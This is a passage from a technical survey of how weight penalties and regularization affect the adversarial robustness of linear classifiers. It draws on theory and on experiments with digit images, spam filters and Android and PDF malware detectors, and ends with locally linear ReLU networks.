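Much of the theory linking weight penalties to adversarial perturbations is about regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. These results don't automatically carry over to classification, because the loss functions have different shapes.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, consider an adversary who changes the whole table of inputs at once. If a norm measures the overall error and a matching norm for tables measures the size of the change, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus a penalty on the coefficients. The proof resembles that of Xu and colleagues. The triangle inequality gives an upper limit on the worst-case error, and one particular change to the table reaches it. For other combinations of these measures, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that training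 against the adversary is in general not the same as adding a penalty.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect shared and separate budgets for the squared loss. Each input may move by its own distance tᵢ, and the average of tᵢ^p may be at most δ^p. As p goes to infinity, every input gets a separate budget of δ, as in adversarial training. With p = 2, the worst-case loss is the square of

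(root mean squared error) + δ‖w‖,

again with the dual norm, so the adversary is equivalent to a plain norm penalty on the root of the usual loss.

Values of p below 2 are excluded because they would make the worst-case squared loss infinite. The squared loss grows with the square of the distance, so an adversary limited only in the average distance could move a tiny share of the data extremely far and raise the average loss without bound. The hinge and softplus losses grow only in proportion to the distance, so the same limit works for classification. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) says that most known equivalences depend on this kind of match between how the loss grows and how the adversary's limit is measured.

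Stefansson and colleagues also show that the fitted model's error on the training inputs falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and as fast as 1/n under stronger assumptions, with a δ that one can choose without knowing how noisy the data are. These rates are for unaltered inputs, so they don't directly measure resistance to attack.

Their threshold for zero weights applies directly to classification if we train a linear classifier by least squares, treating the labels +1 and −1 as numbers to predict. With balanced classes, their formula gives zero weights exactly when δ is at least half the distance between the class means, for every p from 2 to infinity. The hinge loss with a plain norm penalty and Euclidean adversarial training have the same threshold.

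## What models of high-dimensional data predict

An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and an adversary can change all of them at once. If that alone makes linear classifiers easy to fool, whatever their weights, a weight penalty can't help much. Whether the number of pixels has this effect depends on how the classifier's score grows as inputs are added, which differs between kinds of data.

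### Many small changes add up

The argument from dimension comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes that small. A linear classifier adds them up instead. With n inputs, the sign perturbation of size ε changes the score by

ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

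where m is the mean absolute weight. The largest change to any one pixel is still ε, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels. With ε = 1/255, it is about 3m for a 28 × 28 image and about 3,900m for an image with a million pixels.

Tanay and Griffin reply that the score grows as well, because it is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio between the change and the score stays constant. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little random noise to both versions, and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the test digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. If the perturbation is spread evenly, both norms work out to about 0.16 per pixel,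 although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

Copying each pixel k times would give roughly this result. If each weight is then divided by k, every score stays the same, as do the L1 norm of the weights and the L∞ distance to the boundary. The Euclidean norm of the weights falls by a factor of √k, so the Euclidean distance rises by √k. With k = 51, a distance of 4.6 becomes 33, close to the measured 31. The weight norm is about seven times smaller for the large images, but the adversary needs the same change per pixel.

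The test doesn't cover data in which the extra features add new information, because interpolated pixels contain almost none. Tanay and Griffin note that a weaker penalty would have given lower error rates, so the test also doesn't show what happens to weakly penalised boundaries at high resolution.

Their second counterexample uses 100 × 100 images, each half noise and half plain black or white. A linear SVM trained without any corrupted images gave the noisy half weights near zero and the plain half nearly equal weights. To reach the SVM's decision boundary, an adversary has to turn the whole plain half grey, which anyone would notice. The example is artificial, but it shows that many inputs and a linear score are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

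Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, find a growth rate between these two. People usually initialise weights with a variance of 1/n, to keep the size of the score steady as n grows. The mean absolute weight m then shrinks like 1/√n, so εmn grows like ε√n. Relative to the score, the adversary still gains from extra inputs, but more slowly than if m stayed fixed. The result differs from Tanay and Griffin's because random weights have no relation to the image, so most of the terms in the score cancel, whereas learned weights can line up with the image so that the terms add.

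### Random boundaries lie close to everything

Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, turn this cancellation into a statement about distances. Choose each of n weights to be +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and set the bias to zero. The weight norm is always √n, so the distance from a point x to the boundary is |w·x|/√n. Squaring w·x gives the terms xᵢ² plus cross terms wᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ. The cross terms average to zero, because wᵢwⱼ is as often +1 as −1. The average squared distance is therefore

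‖x‖²/n.

For the point whose coordinates are all 1, this equals 1, so the average distance is at most 1 for any n. As n grows, the average approaches √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 by the central limit theorem. The published proof gives each weight's variance as 0.25 instead of 1, but this doesn't affect the order of magnitude. The best boundary through the origin has equal weights and lies √n from the point. With 784 inputs, that is 28 units, or 35 times the average for a random boundary.

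Megyeri and colleagues conclude that the boundary farthest from the data is very unusual and suspect that training has trouble finding it. Under a weak penalty, noisy examples can push the boundary away from this position, and most others are close to the data. Also, once the weights are large and the training points are on their correct sides, the loss is nearly flat, so the algorithm has little to guide it. In their experiments, the distance to the boundary settled much more slowly than the accuracy.

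The proposition concerns random weights, and extending it to trained weights is only a conjecture, but part of that extension can be made exact. Each step of gradient descent on the loss adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so any part of the starting weights at right angles to all the training inputs never changes. The weights on corner pixels that are black in every digit are an example. If this leftover part is as long as the learned part, it reduces every distance to the boundary by a factor of 1.41. If it is three times as long, the factor is 3.16. The leftover part has no effect on accuracy, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal it. A squared weight penalty shrinks it at every step, and starting from zero weights avoids it.

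The same cancellation protects a classifier against random noise. A random perturbation of length ε typically changes the score by about ε‖w‖/√n, so with 784 inputs it has to be about 28 times as long as the worst-case perturbation to have the same effect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a related result for a model with two classes. If a linear classifier has to withstand all but a share ρ of the perturbations in a ball, the resulting loss of accuracy vanishes in high dimensions for any ρ above zero but remains at ρ = 0. High dimension therefore widens the gap between random and adversarial perturbations partly by making the random ones harmless.

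### Letting inputs and samples grow together

Predicting errors on new inputs requires assumptions about the data. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) draw all inputs from a single Gaussian distribution centred at zero. A fixed weight vector, the "teacher", labels each input by the sign of its score, possibly with some noise. The researchers train a linear classifier without a bias on n labelled examples, with a squared weight penalty and optional adversarial training. Both n and the input dimension d go to infinity while n/d stays fixed.

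In this limit, random variation in the sampled data averages out. The error rates depend on a few quantities, such as the angle between the learned weights and the teacher's. Tanner and colleagues find these quantities by solving eight equations numerically. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agree well with the predictions.

If all features are independent with variance 1 and the labels have no noise, the error rate on clean inputs is the angle divided by 180°. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an adversary can push across its boundary. Adding the two gives the robust error. For Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5, the formulas give:

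| Angle to teacher | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 38% | 38% |
| 30° | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| 60° | 33% | 21% | 55% |
| 90° | 50% | 19% | 69% |

The weight norm cancels out of these formulas, so a penalty can help only by changing the angle. The boundary error falls as the angle grows, but only because the classifier makes fewer correct predictions that a perturbation could flip.

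Even the teacher's own weights have a robust error of 38%. With 784 dimensions, a typical input is about 28 units long, so the adversary needs to change it by less than 2% of its length. Many dimensions make every linear classifier fragile in this model because the label depends on one direction, along which the data don't spread out further as d grows, and there is no gap between the classes. By contrast, the class means in Megyeri and colleagues' artificial data are √n apart, so the distance to a good boundary grows as fast as the length of the inputs. The enlarged digits behave like the artificial data.

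Real images also violate other assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, pixel values are bounded, and digits form clusters rather than a single cloud divided into two classes. Researchers in this field cite "universality" results, according to which Gaussian models often predict the errors for other data well, but these results also hold only under certain conditions.

### When robustness costs accuracy

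Tanner and colleagues prove that when the data have only one type of feature, adversarial training loses its advantage over ordinary training as the amount of data grows. The two methods' clean errors differ by at most a constant divided by n/d, and so do their robust errors. This fits the table, where the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

When some features are easier to attack than others, protecting them involves a trade-off. In a model with two blocks of equally useful features, one robust and one not, protecting the non-robust block more strongly during training lowers the boundary error but raises the clean error, so their total can rise or fall. Tanner and colleagues give a condition under which shifting protection towards the non-robust block lowers the total, and this condition always holds if the attack is small enough. Protecting all features equally also worked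 well, because it affects the non-robust features most.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the direction of the attack. If the adversary mainly changes features unrelated to the label, the classifier can ignore them, so strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy. Ignoring features that determine the label causes mistakes, so when the adversary changes those, the best strength of adversarial training has to be found by cross-validation. The first case resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilting, where the boundary depends on directions that barely help accuracy.

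Tuning an ordinary squared-norm penalty did not reproduce the effect of adversarial training in this model. For small perturbations, Tanner and colleagues approximate the adversarial loss as the ordinary loss plus two penalties, one on the unsquared norm and one on its square. Xu and colleagues' theorem for a shared budget has only the penalty on the unsquared norm.

### Matching the penalty to the perturbation

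*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model to study which norm to penalise. It combines adversarial training with a penalty λΣ|wᵢ|^r, which is the squared L2 penalty when r = 2 and the L1 penalty when r = 1.

For independent features with variance 1, the damage from an L∞ perturbation of size ε depends on ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖, the largest change in the score divided by the score's standard deviation. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖ is 1 if only one feature has a nonzero weight and √d if all d weights are equally large. An L1 penalty favours a few large weights and so keeps the ratio low. But if the teacher uses all the features, the penalty makes the classifier less accurate.

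The computed errors follow this pattern. With each penalty's strength tuned, L1 does better than L2 against L∞ attacks when data are scarce and perturbations are large. When n equals d, the best exponent r falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε grows, so an exponent between 1 and 2 is best for some perturbation sizes. If the adversary can move some features farther than others, the best of the penalties compared penalizes the weights on those features more heavily.

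The advantage of L1 is less impressive when data are very scarce. As n/d goes to zero, its boundary error also goes to zero, but its clean error approaches the 50% expected from guessing. The other penalties still do worse under attack.

Vilucchio and colleagues also derive a bound for new inputs that doesn't assume Gaussian data. For Euclidean perturbations and weight norms up to W, the robust error is, with 95% probability, at most the share of training points whose functional margin is 1 or less after the attack, plus

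2W(R + ε/2)/√n + 3√(ln 40/(2n)),

where R is the length of the longest input. A smaller W lowers the extra terms but makes it harder for training points to reach a functional margin of 1. For 12,000 digit images with R = 28 and ε = 1, the extra terms add 56 percentage points at W = 1, which makes the bound nearly useless. At W = 0.1 they add only 9 points, but a training point must then be more than 11 units from the boundary to count as safe. In Tanay and Griffin's test, a perturbation of 4.6 was enough to get 99% of the small digits misclassified. Vilucchio and colleagues themselves treat the bound as a qualitative guide to which norm to penalise.

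### Attacks that leave the true label alone

The teacher's 38% robust error is odd because its boundary is correct by definition. An adversary who pushes an input across that boundary has changed the true class, as when someone redraws a 3 as a 7. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates such cases from real failures by calling an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the teacher's score unchanged.

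A consistent perturbation must be at right angles to the teacher's weights, so only the part of the learned weights in those directions helps the adversary. Call this part w⊥. For Euclidean perturbations, the shortest consistent attack has length

|s(x)|/‖w⊥‖.

For the earlier point P = (3, 4), with w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, suppose the true class depends only on the second feature. The adversary may then change only the first, so w⊥ = (3, 0) and the distance is 20/3 ≈ 6.67 instead of 4.

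Without label noise, the robust error under consistent attacks of size ε equals the ordinary robust error at the smaller size ε‖w⊥‖/‖w‖. For Euclidean attacks, the ratio ‖w⊥‖/‖w‖ is the sine of the angle between the learned and true weights. In the table's setting, restricting the attacker to consistent attacks lowers the robust error from 42% to 28% for a classifier at 30° and from 38% to zero for the teacher.

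Consistent attacks still become easier in high dimensions if the learned weights are imperfect. With independent features, an angle of 60° and a perturbation a tenth as long as a typical input, the formula gives a 22% chance that a consistent attack exists for 10 features, 61% for 100 and 98% for 784. With correlated features, the chance falls when most of the variance lies along the teacher's direction. It is higher for classifiers whose stray weights fall on low-variance directions.

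To reduce the danger, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro suggest aligning the weights better with the teacher's or penalising the dual norm, which limits the size of w⊥. The penalty has to shrink w⊥ more than the rest of the weights, because shrinking everything equally leaves the distance unchanged. More data also help, and the consistent error falls faster than the ordinary robust error as n/d grows. Under their assumptions, the consistent error stays above zero at any finite n/d, because even the best possible method can't recover the teacher's weights exactly.

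They also study classifiers whose many features are built from a smaller set of hidden variables, where the adversary attacks the hidden variables directly. Over the range they plot, adding features lowers the total error under consistent attacks but slightly raises the share of inputs whose classification those attacks change from right to wrong. Both trends reverse when there are vastly more features than samples, so the number of features alone doesn't determine how fragile the classifier is.

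Experiments with images of 0s and 1s showed similar trends, but the labels came from a linear classifier trained on transformed images. This labelling gave each image a known true score, which the definition of a consistent attack requires. Ordinary images of digits have no such score, only people's judgement of what they show.

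## Experiments on digits, spam and malware

Most experiments on weight penalties in linear classifiers date from 2016 to 2019, and few people have repeated them since. Some researchers measured how far the data lie from the decision boundary, while others ran attacks and counted the errors.

### Distances for every pair of digits

In 2018, Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images of each digit. For each pair they tried 81 values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million, each about 26% larger than the one before, which makes 3,645 classifiers.

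Training error was lowest when λ was small, adversarial distance was highest when λ was large, and test error was lowest at an intermediate value. Increasing λ from its smallest value therefore improves both accuracy on new images and the average distance to the boundary until test error reaches its minimum. Beyond that point, increasing λ further still raises the average distance but lowers accuracy.

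The location of the peak in adversarial distance was predictable from theory, because an SVM on balanced classes reaches the centroid direction at a finite λ. Carmichael and Marron's threshold of 98 becomes about 6.4 million if pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and the top of Tanay and Griffin's range exceeds the threshold on either scale. The size of the differences between the pairs of digits is more informative.

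For 7s and 9s, which are hard to separate, the boundary tilts almost to 90° as the penalty weakens. The SVM fits a few difficult training images by turning towards directions in which the digits hardly vary. An image and its mirror image across the boundary then look nearly the same. The 0s and 1s are easy to separate, so there are few difficult images to make the boundary tilt, and the penalty may have little effect.

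Tanay and Griffin summarised each classifier by the mean distance from its boundary to the training images, which distant images can raise even if others are very close to the boundary. They didn't report robust accuracy, but computing it for a linear classifier doesn't require an attack. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of images with a signed distance greater than ε.

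Megyeri and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2019 with logistic regression on 3s and 7s. They had about 6,000 images per digit and kept a sixth of them for testing. They also resized the images to 10 × 10, 18 × 18 and 36 × 36 pixels, and divided each distance by √n, where n is the number of pixels, so that they could compare distances across image sizes.

The penalty was also increased in proportion to n, because copying each pixel k times divides the squared norm by k for the same scores.

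The distance to the boundary kept growing as the penalty increased, while accuracy tended to fall. Results at the four image sizes were almost the same. All the accuracies in the plots are between 94.5% and 99.5%, so even the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. The normalised distances are all below 0.1, which for a 28 × 28 image means a Euclidean distance of less than 2.8.

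Tanay and Griffin found the best test error at a moderate penalty, but in Megyeri and colleagues' experiments even weak penalties lowered accuracy. The number of training images may partly explain the difference. Megyeri and colleagues had about 10,000, compared with 6,000 for each of Tanay and Griffin's pairs, and a classifier trained on more data benefits less from a penalty that reduces overfitting.

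The trade-off almost disappeared when the classifier was trained on two artificial Gaussian classes. In nearly every case it achieved both the best accuracy and the greatest distance. These data contain no noisy examples, and in high dimensions there is a wide gap between the classes. The exceptions occurred with weak penalties in high dimensions, where the loss became so flat that training stalled before reaching the best boundary, even with a very strict stopping rule.

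During training, the distance between the data and the boundary took much longer to settle than the accuracy did. Training that stops when accuracy levels off may therefore end while the boundary is still moving away from the data. On digits without a penalty, the distance instead rose and then fell as the weights grew. Stopping early would help there, but accuracy alone doesn't show when the distance has peaked.

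### Attacks on 3s and 7s

In 2018 Galloway and colleagues revisited Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression test, using the same sign attack at ε = 0.25. In their best-known result, the error rate under attack fell from 99% to 59%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 1.6% to 4%, which they considered a good trade-off.

However, the classifier behind that result did not start from random weights. Its starting weights were the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier. The other runs make it easier to see what the penalty contributed:

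| Classifier | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' original | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of class means, before training | 5.2% | about 60% |
| Same start, then trained with L2 penalty (λ = 0.05) | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 penalty (λ = 3.25) | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 penalty (λ = 3.25) | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training (ε = 0.25) | about 4% | about 29% |

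The starting weights alone account for 39 of the 40 percentage points. Training then improved both columns by about one point. It had little chance to do more, because it ran for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimiser, Adam, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight could move by much more than 0.1.

The run from random weights with an L2 penalty is the fairer test of weight decay. It misclassified 64% of the attacked images, which is nearly as good as the result with the special start. Galloway and colleagues report that training from scratch with an L2 penalty eventually gives about the same weights as the difference of means. So training with the penalty can reach this direction without the special start, and it is the direction that makes the classifier harder to fool.

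The values of λ are harder to interpret. With pixels from 0 to 1 and classes of equal size, the printed formula for the L1 penalty implies that every weight should be zero for any λ above 0.25. Yet λ = 3.25 gave a working classifier, so the code presumably scales the loss or the penalty differently. The comparison between L1 and L2 is still useful because both classifiers had about the same clean error.

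Theory may explain the advantage of L1. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* compares upper bounds on the robust error under L∞ attacks, assuming that some linear classifier classifies every input correctly even under attack. If both the inputs and that classifier's weights are mostly zeros, L1 and L2 should do about equally well without an attack, and L1 should gain an advantage as ε grows. If the inputs are mostly zeros but the weights are not, L2 should do better. Images of digits are mostly black, so the result for 3s and 7s fits the first case if a few pixels are enough to distinguish the digits. But the actual errors could be ordered differently from the bounds.

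### Why one attack size isn't enough

With a much stronger L1 penalty, λ = 32, the error under the sign attack fell to 25%, the lowest that Galloway and colleagues report. They still prefer L2 because strong L1 penalties, like adversarial training, concentrated the weights on a few pixels, and they suspect that such classifiers would be easy to fool in other ways.

To check, they chose the pixels with the most extreme weights and set them to full brightness. In their plot, the adversarially trained classifier did no better than chance after only about 20 changed pixels. An undefended classifier did well against this attack but badly against the sign attack. The L2-penalised classifier that started from the class means did reasonably well against both, and its accuracy fell gradually as the attacks grew.

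The few-pixel comparison may be somewhat unfair. Galloway and colleagues describe choosing the pixels from the weights of the adversarially trained and L1-penalised classifiers. If they used the same pixels against the other classifiers, the attack wasn't designed for those. The strongest few-pixel attack on a linear classifier would choose pixels separately for each classifier and image, based on how much changing each pixel could still shift the score.

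The size of the sign attack also matters. If no pixel reaches its limit, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 7. The normalised distances in Megyeri and colleagues' experiment imply an average distance to the boundary of less than 2.8. The two distances are not directly comparable, because a sign attack wastes some of its length on pixels with tiny weights, but they suggest that ε = 0.25 is a large perturbation for this task.

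The attacked images confirm this, as Galloway and colleagues found them ambiguous even to people. The average 3 was clearly visible in images that were originally 7s. Some of the 59% are not adversarial examples in Tanay and Griffin's sense, because a person might not be sure of the right answer either. At a smaller ε, the same classifiers could look much safer or rank in a different order.

The maximum change per pixel also doesn't fully measure an attack's size. The ordinary sign attack gave an error rate of 59.1% with a mean Euclidean distortion of 4.57%, while the version that follows the gradient itself gave 58.9% with a distortion of 4.00%.

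### Spam filters and PDF malware

People who write spam or malware usually want to change as few features as possible, because an email has to remain readable and a malicious program has to keep working. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested weight penalties against this kind of adversary in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*.

The spam data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate emails and 50,000 spam emails. Each of 200 features recorded whether a particular word was present, and the adversary could add or remove words. The malware data consisted of about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious PDF files, with 114 features that counted keywords for actions such as opening another document. The adversary could only add keywords to these files, because removing one might break the file.

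When features are either 0 or 1, each change moves the score by the size of one weight. If the largest weight is 0.5, an attacker must change at least four features to bring an email with a score of 2 to the boundary. If the largest weight is 0.1, the attacker must change at least 20. The number of changes is again the L1 distance, whose dual norm is the size of the largest weight.

It therefore matters how evenly the classifier spreads its weights over the features. Demontis and colleagues measure this with

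E = ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞),

where d is the number of features, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖∞ is the largest of them. This weight evenness is the average absolute weight divided by the largest. It is 1 if all the weights are equally large and 1/d if only one is nonzero.

Suppose a spam filter has 200 weights of size 0.1, so E = 1. Another has four weights of size 0.5 and 196 of about 0.092. Both have an L1 norm of 20, but the second has E = 0.2. An adversary may need only four word changes to bring a score of 2 down to zero in the second filter, compared with 20 in the first. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten would change neither E nor the number of words to edit.

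An L∞ penalty limits the largest weight and so encourages even weights. The drawback is that it leaves few weights at exactly zero, and zeros save time and memory on a phone. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise that they call the octagonal penalty:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The L1 part sets some weights to zero, and the L∞ part limits the largest weights. Raising ρ makes the classifier more secure against attacks that change only a few features, but leaves fewer weights at zero. The name comes from the two-feature case, where the weight vectors with a penalty of at most 1 form an octagon.

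They compared five SVMs that differed only in the penalty: L2, L∞, L1, octagonal, and the elastic net, which combines L1 with squared L2. The adversary knew the weights exactly. On both datasets, the L∞-penalised SVM lost performance most slowly as the number of changed features grew. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure and had many more zero weights.

The experiments measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of malicious items caught against the share of legitimate items flagged by mistake. They used only the part of the curve where at most 10% of legitimate items are flagged. The curve depends on how the scores rank the items, not on where the boundary lies, so a badly placed bias can raise the error rate of a strongly penalised SVM but doesn't affect the curve.

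The classifier with more even weights wasn't always harder to fool. On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM was harder to fool than the ordinary SVM, even though its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues explain that E allows for any kind of change, whereas this adversary could only add keywords. Adding a keyword helps the adversary only if the keyword has a negative weight, which counts towards "legitimate", so the evenness of the positive weights is irrelevant.

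In a small demonstration on an image of a 9, the ranking of the SVMs depended on the attack. When the adversary had an L1 budget equal to changing about eight pixels from black to white, the L∞ and octagonal SVMs were the hardest to fool. With a Euclidean budget, which allows small changes to many pixels, the L2 and elastic-net SVMs did better. This matches the theory, but a single image only illustrates it.

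The main experiments were also small. Each run used 1,000 items, half for training and half for testing, so there were 250 malicious test items to attack. A detection rate measured on 250 items has a standard error of up to about three percentage points. Averaging over five runs reduces this error, but small gaps between the penalties could still be due to chance.

The tuning is another limitation. Demontis and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest sum of clean performance, a bonus for evenness and a bonus for zeros. The bonus for evenness directly favours security against this adversary, so the results don't show how each penalty would perform if tuned in the usual way. Because they compared types of penalty rather than strengths, they also didn't test whether a smaller norm is better.

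### Android malware

The group's next study, *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), used Drebin, a detector that classifies Android apps with a linear SVM. Each feature records whether an app contains a certain item, such as a permission to send text messages or a particular network address. The study kept the hinge loss and the squared L2 penalty and added limits on the individual weights, which makes the weights more even.

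The new detector was harder to evade than the ordinary SVM and other existing methods, and it detected only slightly less unaltered malware. The limit on each weight matters more here than the total weight norm, because without that limit a few suspicious features can determine the classification.

The experiment excluded heavier disguises, such as encrypting the program or downloading the malicious part later, because a detector that only reads the app's files can't deal with them whatever its weights are.

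### A repeat with full attack curves

The best-designed test of penalty strength appears in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), a study of whether an attack designed for one classifier also fools another. Demontis, Melis and colleagues trained a weakly and a strongly penalised version of each type of classifier, choosing the settings so that both versions had similar accuracy on unaltered data.

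Three of the classifier types were linear: the SVM, logistic regression and the ridge classifier, which treats the labels as numbers and fits them by least squares with a squared L2 penalty. The digits were 8s and 9s, with 5,900 training images and 1,000 test images in each of ten random splits. A plot shows each classifier's error under adversarial perturbations with Euclidean norms from 0 to 5.

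For every type, the strongly penalised version was less vulnerable. At ε = 1, a two-sided binomial test gave a p-value below 0.01 for each type. With ten splits, this means the strongly penalised version was less vulnerable on all ten, since nine out of ten would give a p-value of 0.02.

This experiment avoids several weaknesses of the earlier ones. It measures errors under attack instead of average distance, covers many attack sizes, and uses random splits of the data instead of a single run. The stronger penalty also left clean accuracy nearly unchanged in these cases.

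But the experiment tested only two penalty strengths per type, and neither was extreme. The SVM used C = 100 and C = 0.01. With 5,900 images and the usual SVM formula, these correspond to λ of about 0.0000008 and 0.008. Even the larger λ is less than one ten-thousandth of the level that guarantees the centroid direction. The experiment therefore supports moving from a very weak to a moderate penalty, but doesn't test the strong penalties at which accuracy and distance conflict.

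They repeated the comparison on Drebin, training on 30,000 apps. To save computation they kept 5,000 of roughly a million features, which reduced the detection rate by about 2%. The adversary could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps but could not remove any. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps, which again prevents a misplaced bias from affecting the comparison. The strongly penalised versions were harder to fool here too.

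A stronger L2 penalty helped even though the L2 norm isn't the dual norm for an adversary who changes few features. A mismatched penalty can thus be better than a very weak one, even if an L∞ penalty or limits on the weights would be better still.

Demontis and colleagues connect the result to the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the input moves. Strongly penalised classifiers had smaller gradients. But rescaling a linear classifier's weights can shrink the gradient without making any input harder to attack. They saw a sign of this in their own experiments, where the weakly penalised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the classifiers but was not the most vulnerable. They warn against comparing gradients between different types of classifier.

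Strong penalties also helped adversaries who didn't know a classifier's weights. Such an adversary can train a substitute on similar data and design the attack against the substitute. Strongly penalised substitutes produced attacks that worked better on average against other classifiers, even when trained on a fifth of the data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the substitutes varying less from one training set to another. This makes sense for linear classifiers, because a strong penalty brings the weights close to the difference between the class means, which varies little between samples. The same stability could make a strongly penalised target easier to imitate.

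### Later tests on linear classifiers

More recent work on linear classifiers mostly compares training methods and does not vary the size of the weights. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) tested a margin-based method on two pairs of digits, 0s against 1s and 3s against 8s, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On the digits, classifiers trained the standard way were highly vulnerable to attack. The margin-based method was competitive with several forms of adversarial training and clearly better on 3s and 8s, the harder pair. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier had low accuracy even without an attack.

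The paper also reports how often random perturbations cause an error. This rate is relevant to faulty sensors, but it is a weak test of security because random changes affect a classifier far less than deliberate ones in high dimensions.

In their 2024 paper, Tanner and colleagues used real images to check their statistical model. One task was to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The classifier got 3.96% of unaltered test images wrong and 6.35% under an attack on all features. The error was 5.95% when the attack concentrated on the features they class as non-robust, but only 4.27% when it concentrated on the robust ones.

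So most of the damage came through the non-robust features, as their theory predicts. This also agrees with Tanay and Griffin's view that a boundary becomes vulnerable by relying on directions in which the data vary little. But these figures all come from one classifier, so this is not a test of weight penalties.

### Choosing the penalty

People usually choose λ by accuracy on held-out data. Among the classifiers that Galloway and colleagues discuss, this rule would select the one with 1.6% clean error and 99% error under attack. Megyeri and colleagues found that the settings with the best accuracy did rather badly on distance, and they warn about this problem.

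Experiments that tune this way can make penalties look less useful than they are, because they measure the robustness of classifiers that weren't tuned for it. Choosing the penalty with the greatest mean distance is also flawed, since it favors strong penalties even when they bring the boundary very close to some of the data. An alternative is to pick the penalty with the best robust accuracy over a realistic range of attack sizes. This takes little extra work for a linear classifier, because the held-out inputs' distances to the boundary determine its robust accuracy at every attack size.

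The problem also affects kernel machines, which are linear only after a transformation of the inputs. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) notes that the best configuration for clean data isn't necessarily the best under attack. In its regression experiments, training against larger perturbations made the models more robust, especially to large attacks, but worse on unaltered inputs.

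In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues published a much larger comparison of kernel machines, on five image datasets and three tabular ones. They chose their main models by accuracy on clean validation data. One of the methods they tested, kernel ridge regression, fits the training data exactly or almost exactly, and they suggest that such a close fit may be compatible with robustness on new inputs.

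## Evidence from neural networks

Many neural networks behave like a linear classifier near any one input, so part of the argument about small weights applies to them. But a neural network has no single weight vector that gives an input's distance to the boundary.

### Networks that are linear near each input

In a small network, the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁ and adds biases, and each unit replaces a negative result with zero. Units of this kind go by the name of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A second layer then combines their outputs into a score. Around an input x there is a region where the same units stay above zero. Setting the rows of W₁ for all the other units to zero gives a matrix W₁ˣ, and throughout the region the score is linear, with weight vector W₂W₁ˣ. Tanay and Griffin therefore write

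s(x) = ‖W₂W₁ˣ‖ · d(x),

where d(x) is the signed distance to the boundary of this local linear classifier. In deeper networks, the gradient of the score with respect to the input takes the place of W₂W₁ˣ. Its norm stretches the loss curve just as the weight norm does for a linear classifier, except that the amount of stretching now differs from input to input.

The distance d(x) is only an approximation, because the boundary may lie outside the region. For example, a network with a single input might have the score s(x) = 4 − max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 1). At x = 0.5 the score is 3.5 and the slope is −1, so the formula gives a distance of 3.5. But at x = 1 the second unit switches on and the slope becomes −4, so the score reaches zero at x = 1.75, a distance of only 1.25.

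In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann note that the linear formula is exact as long as the perturbed input stays in the same linear region of the network. They found that the formula often remains a good approximation well outside that region, and that adversarial training makes networks more linear around the data.

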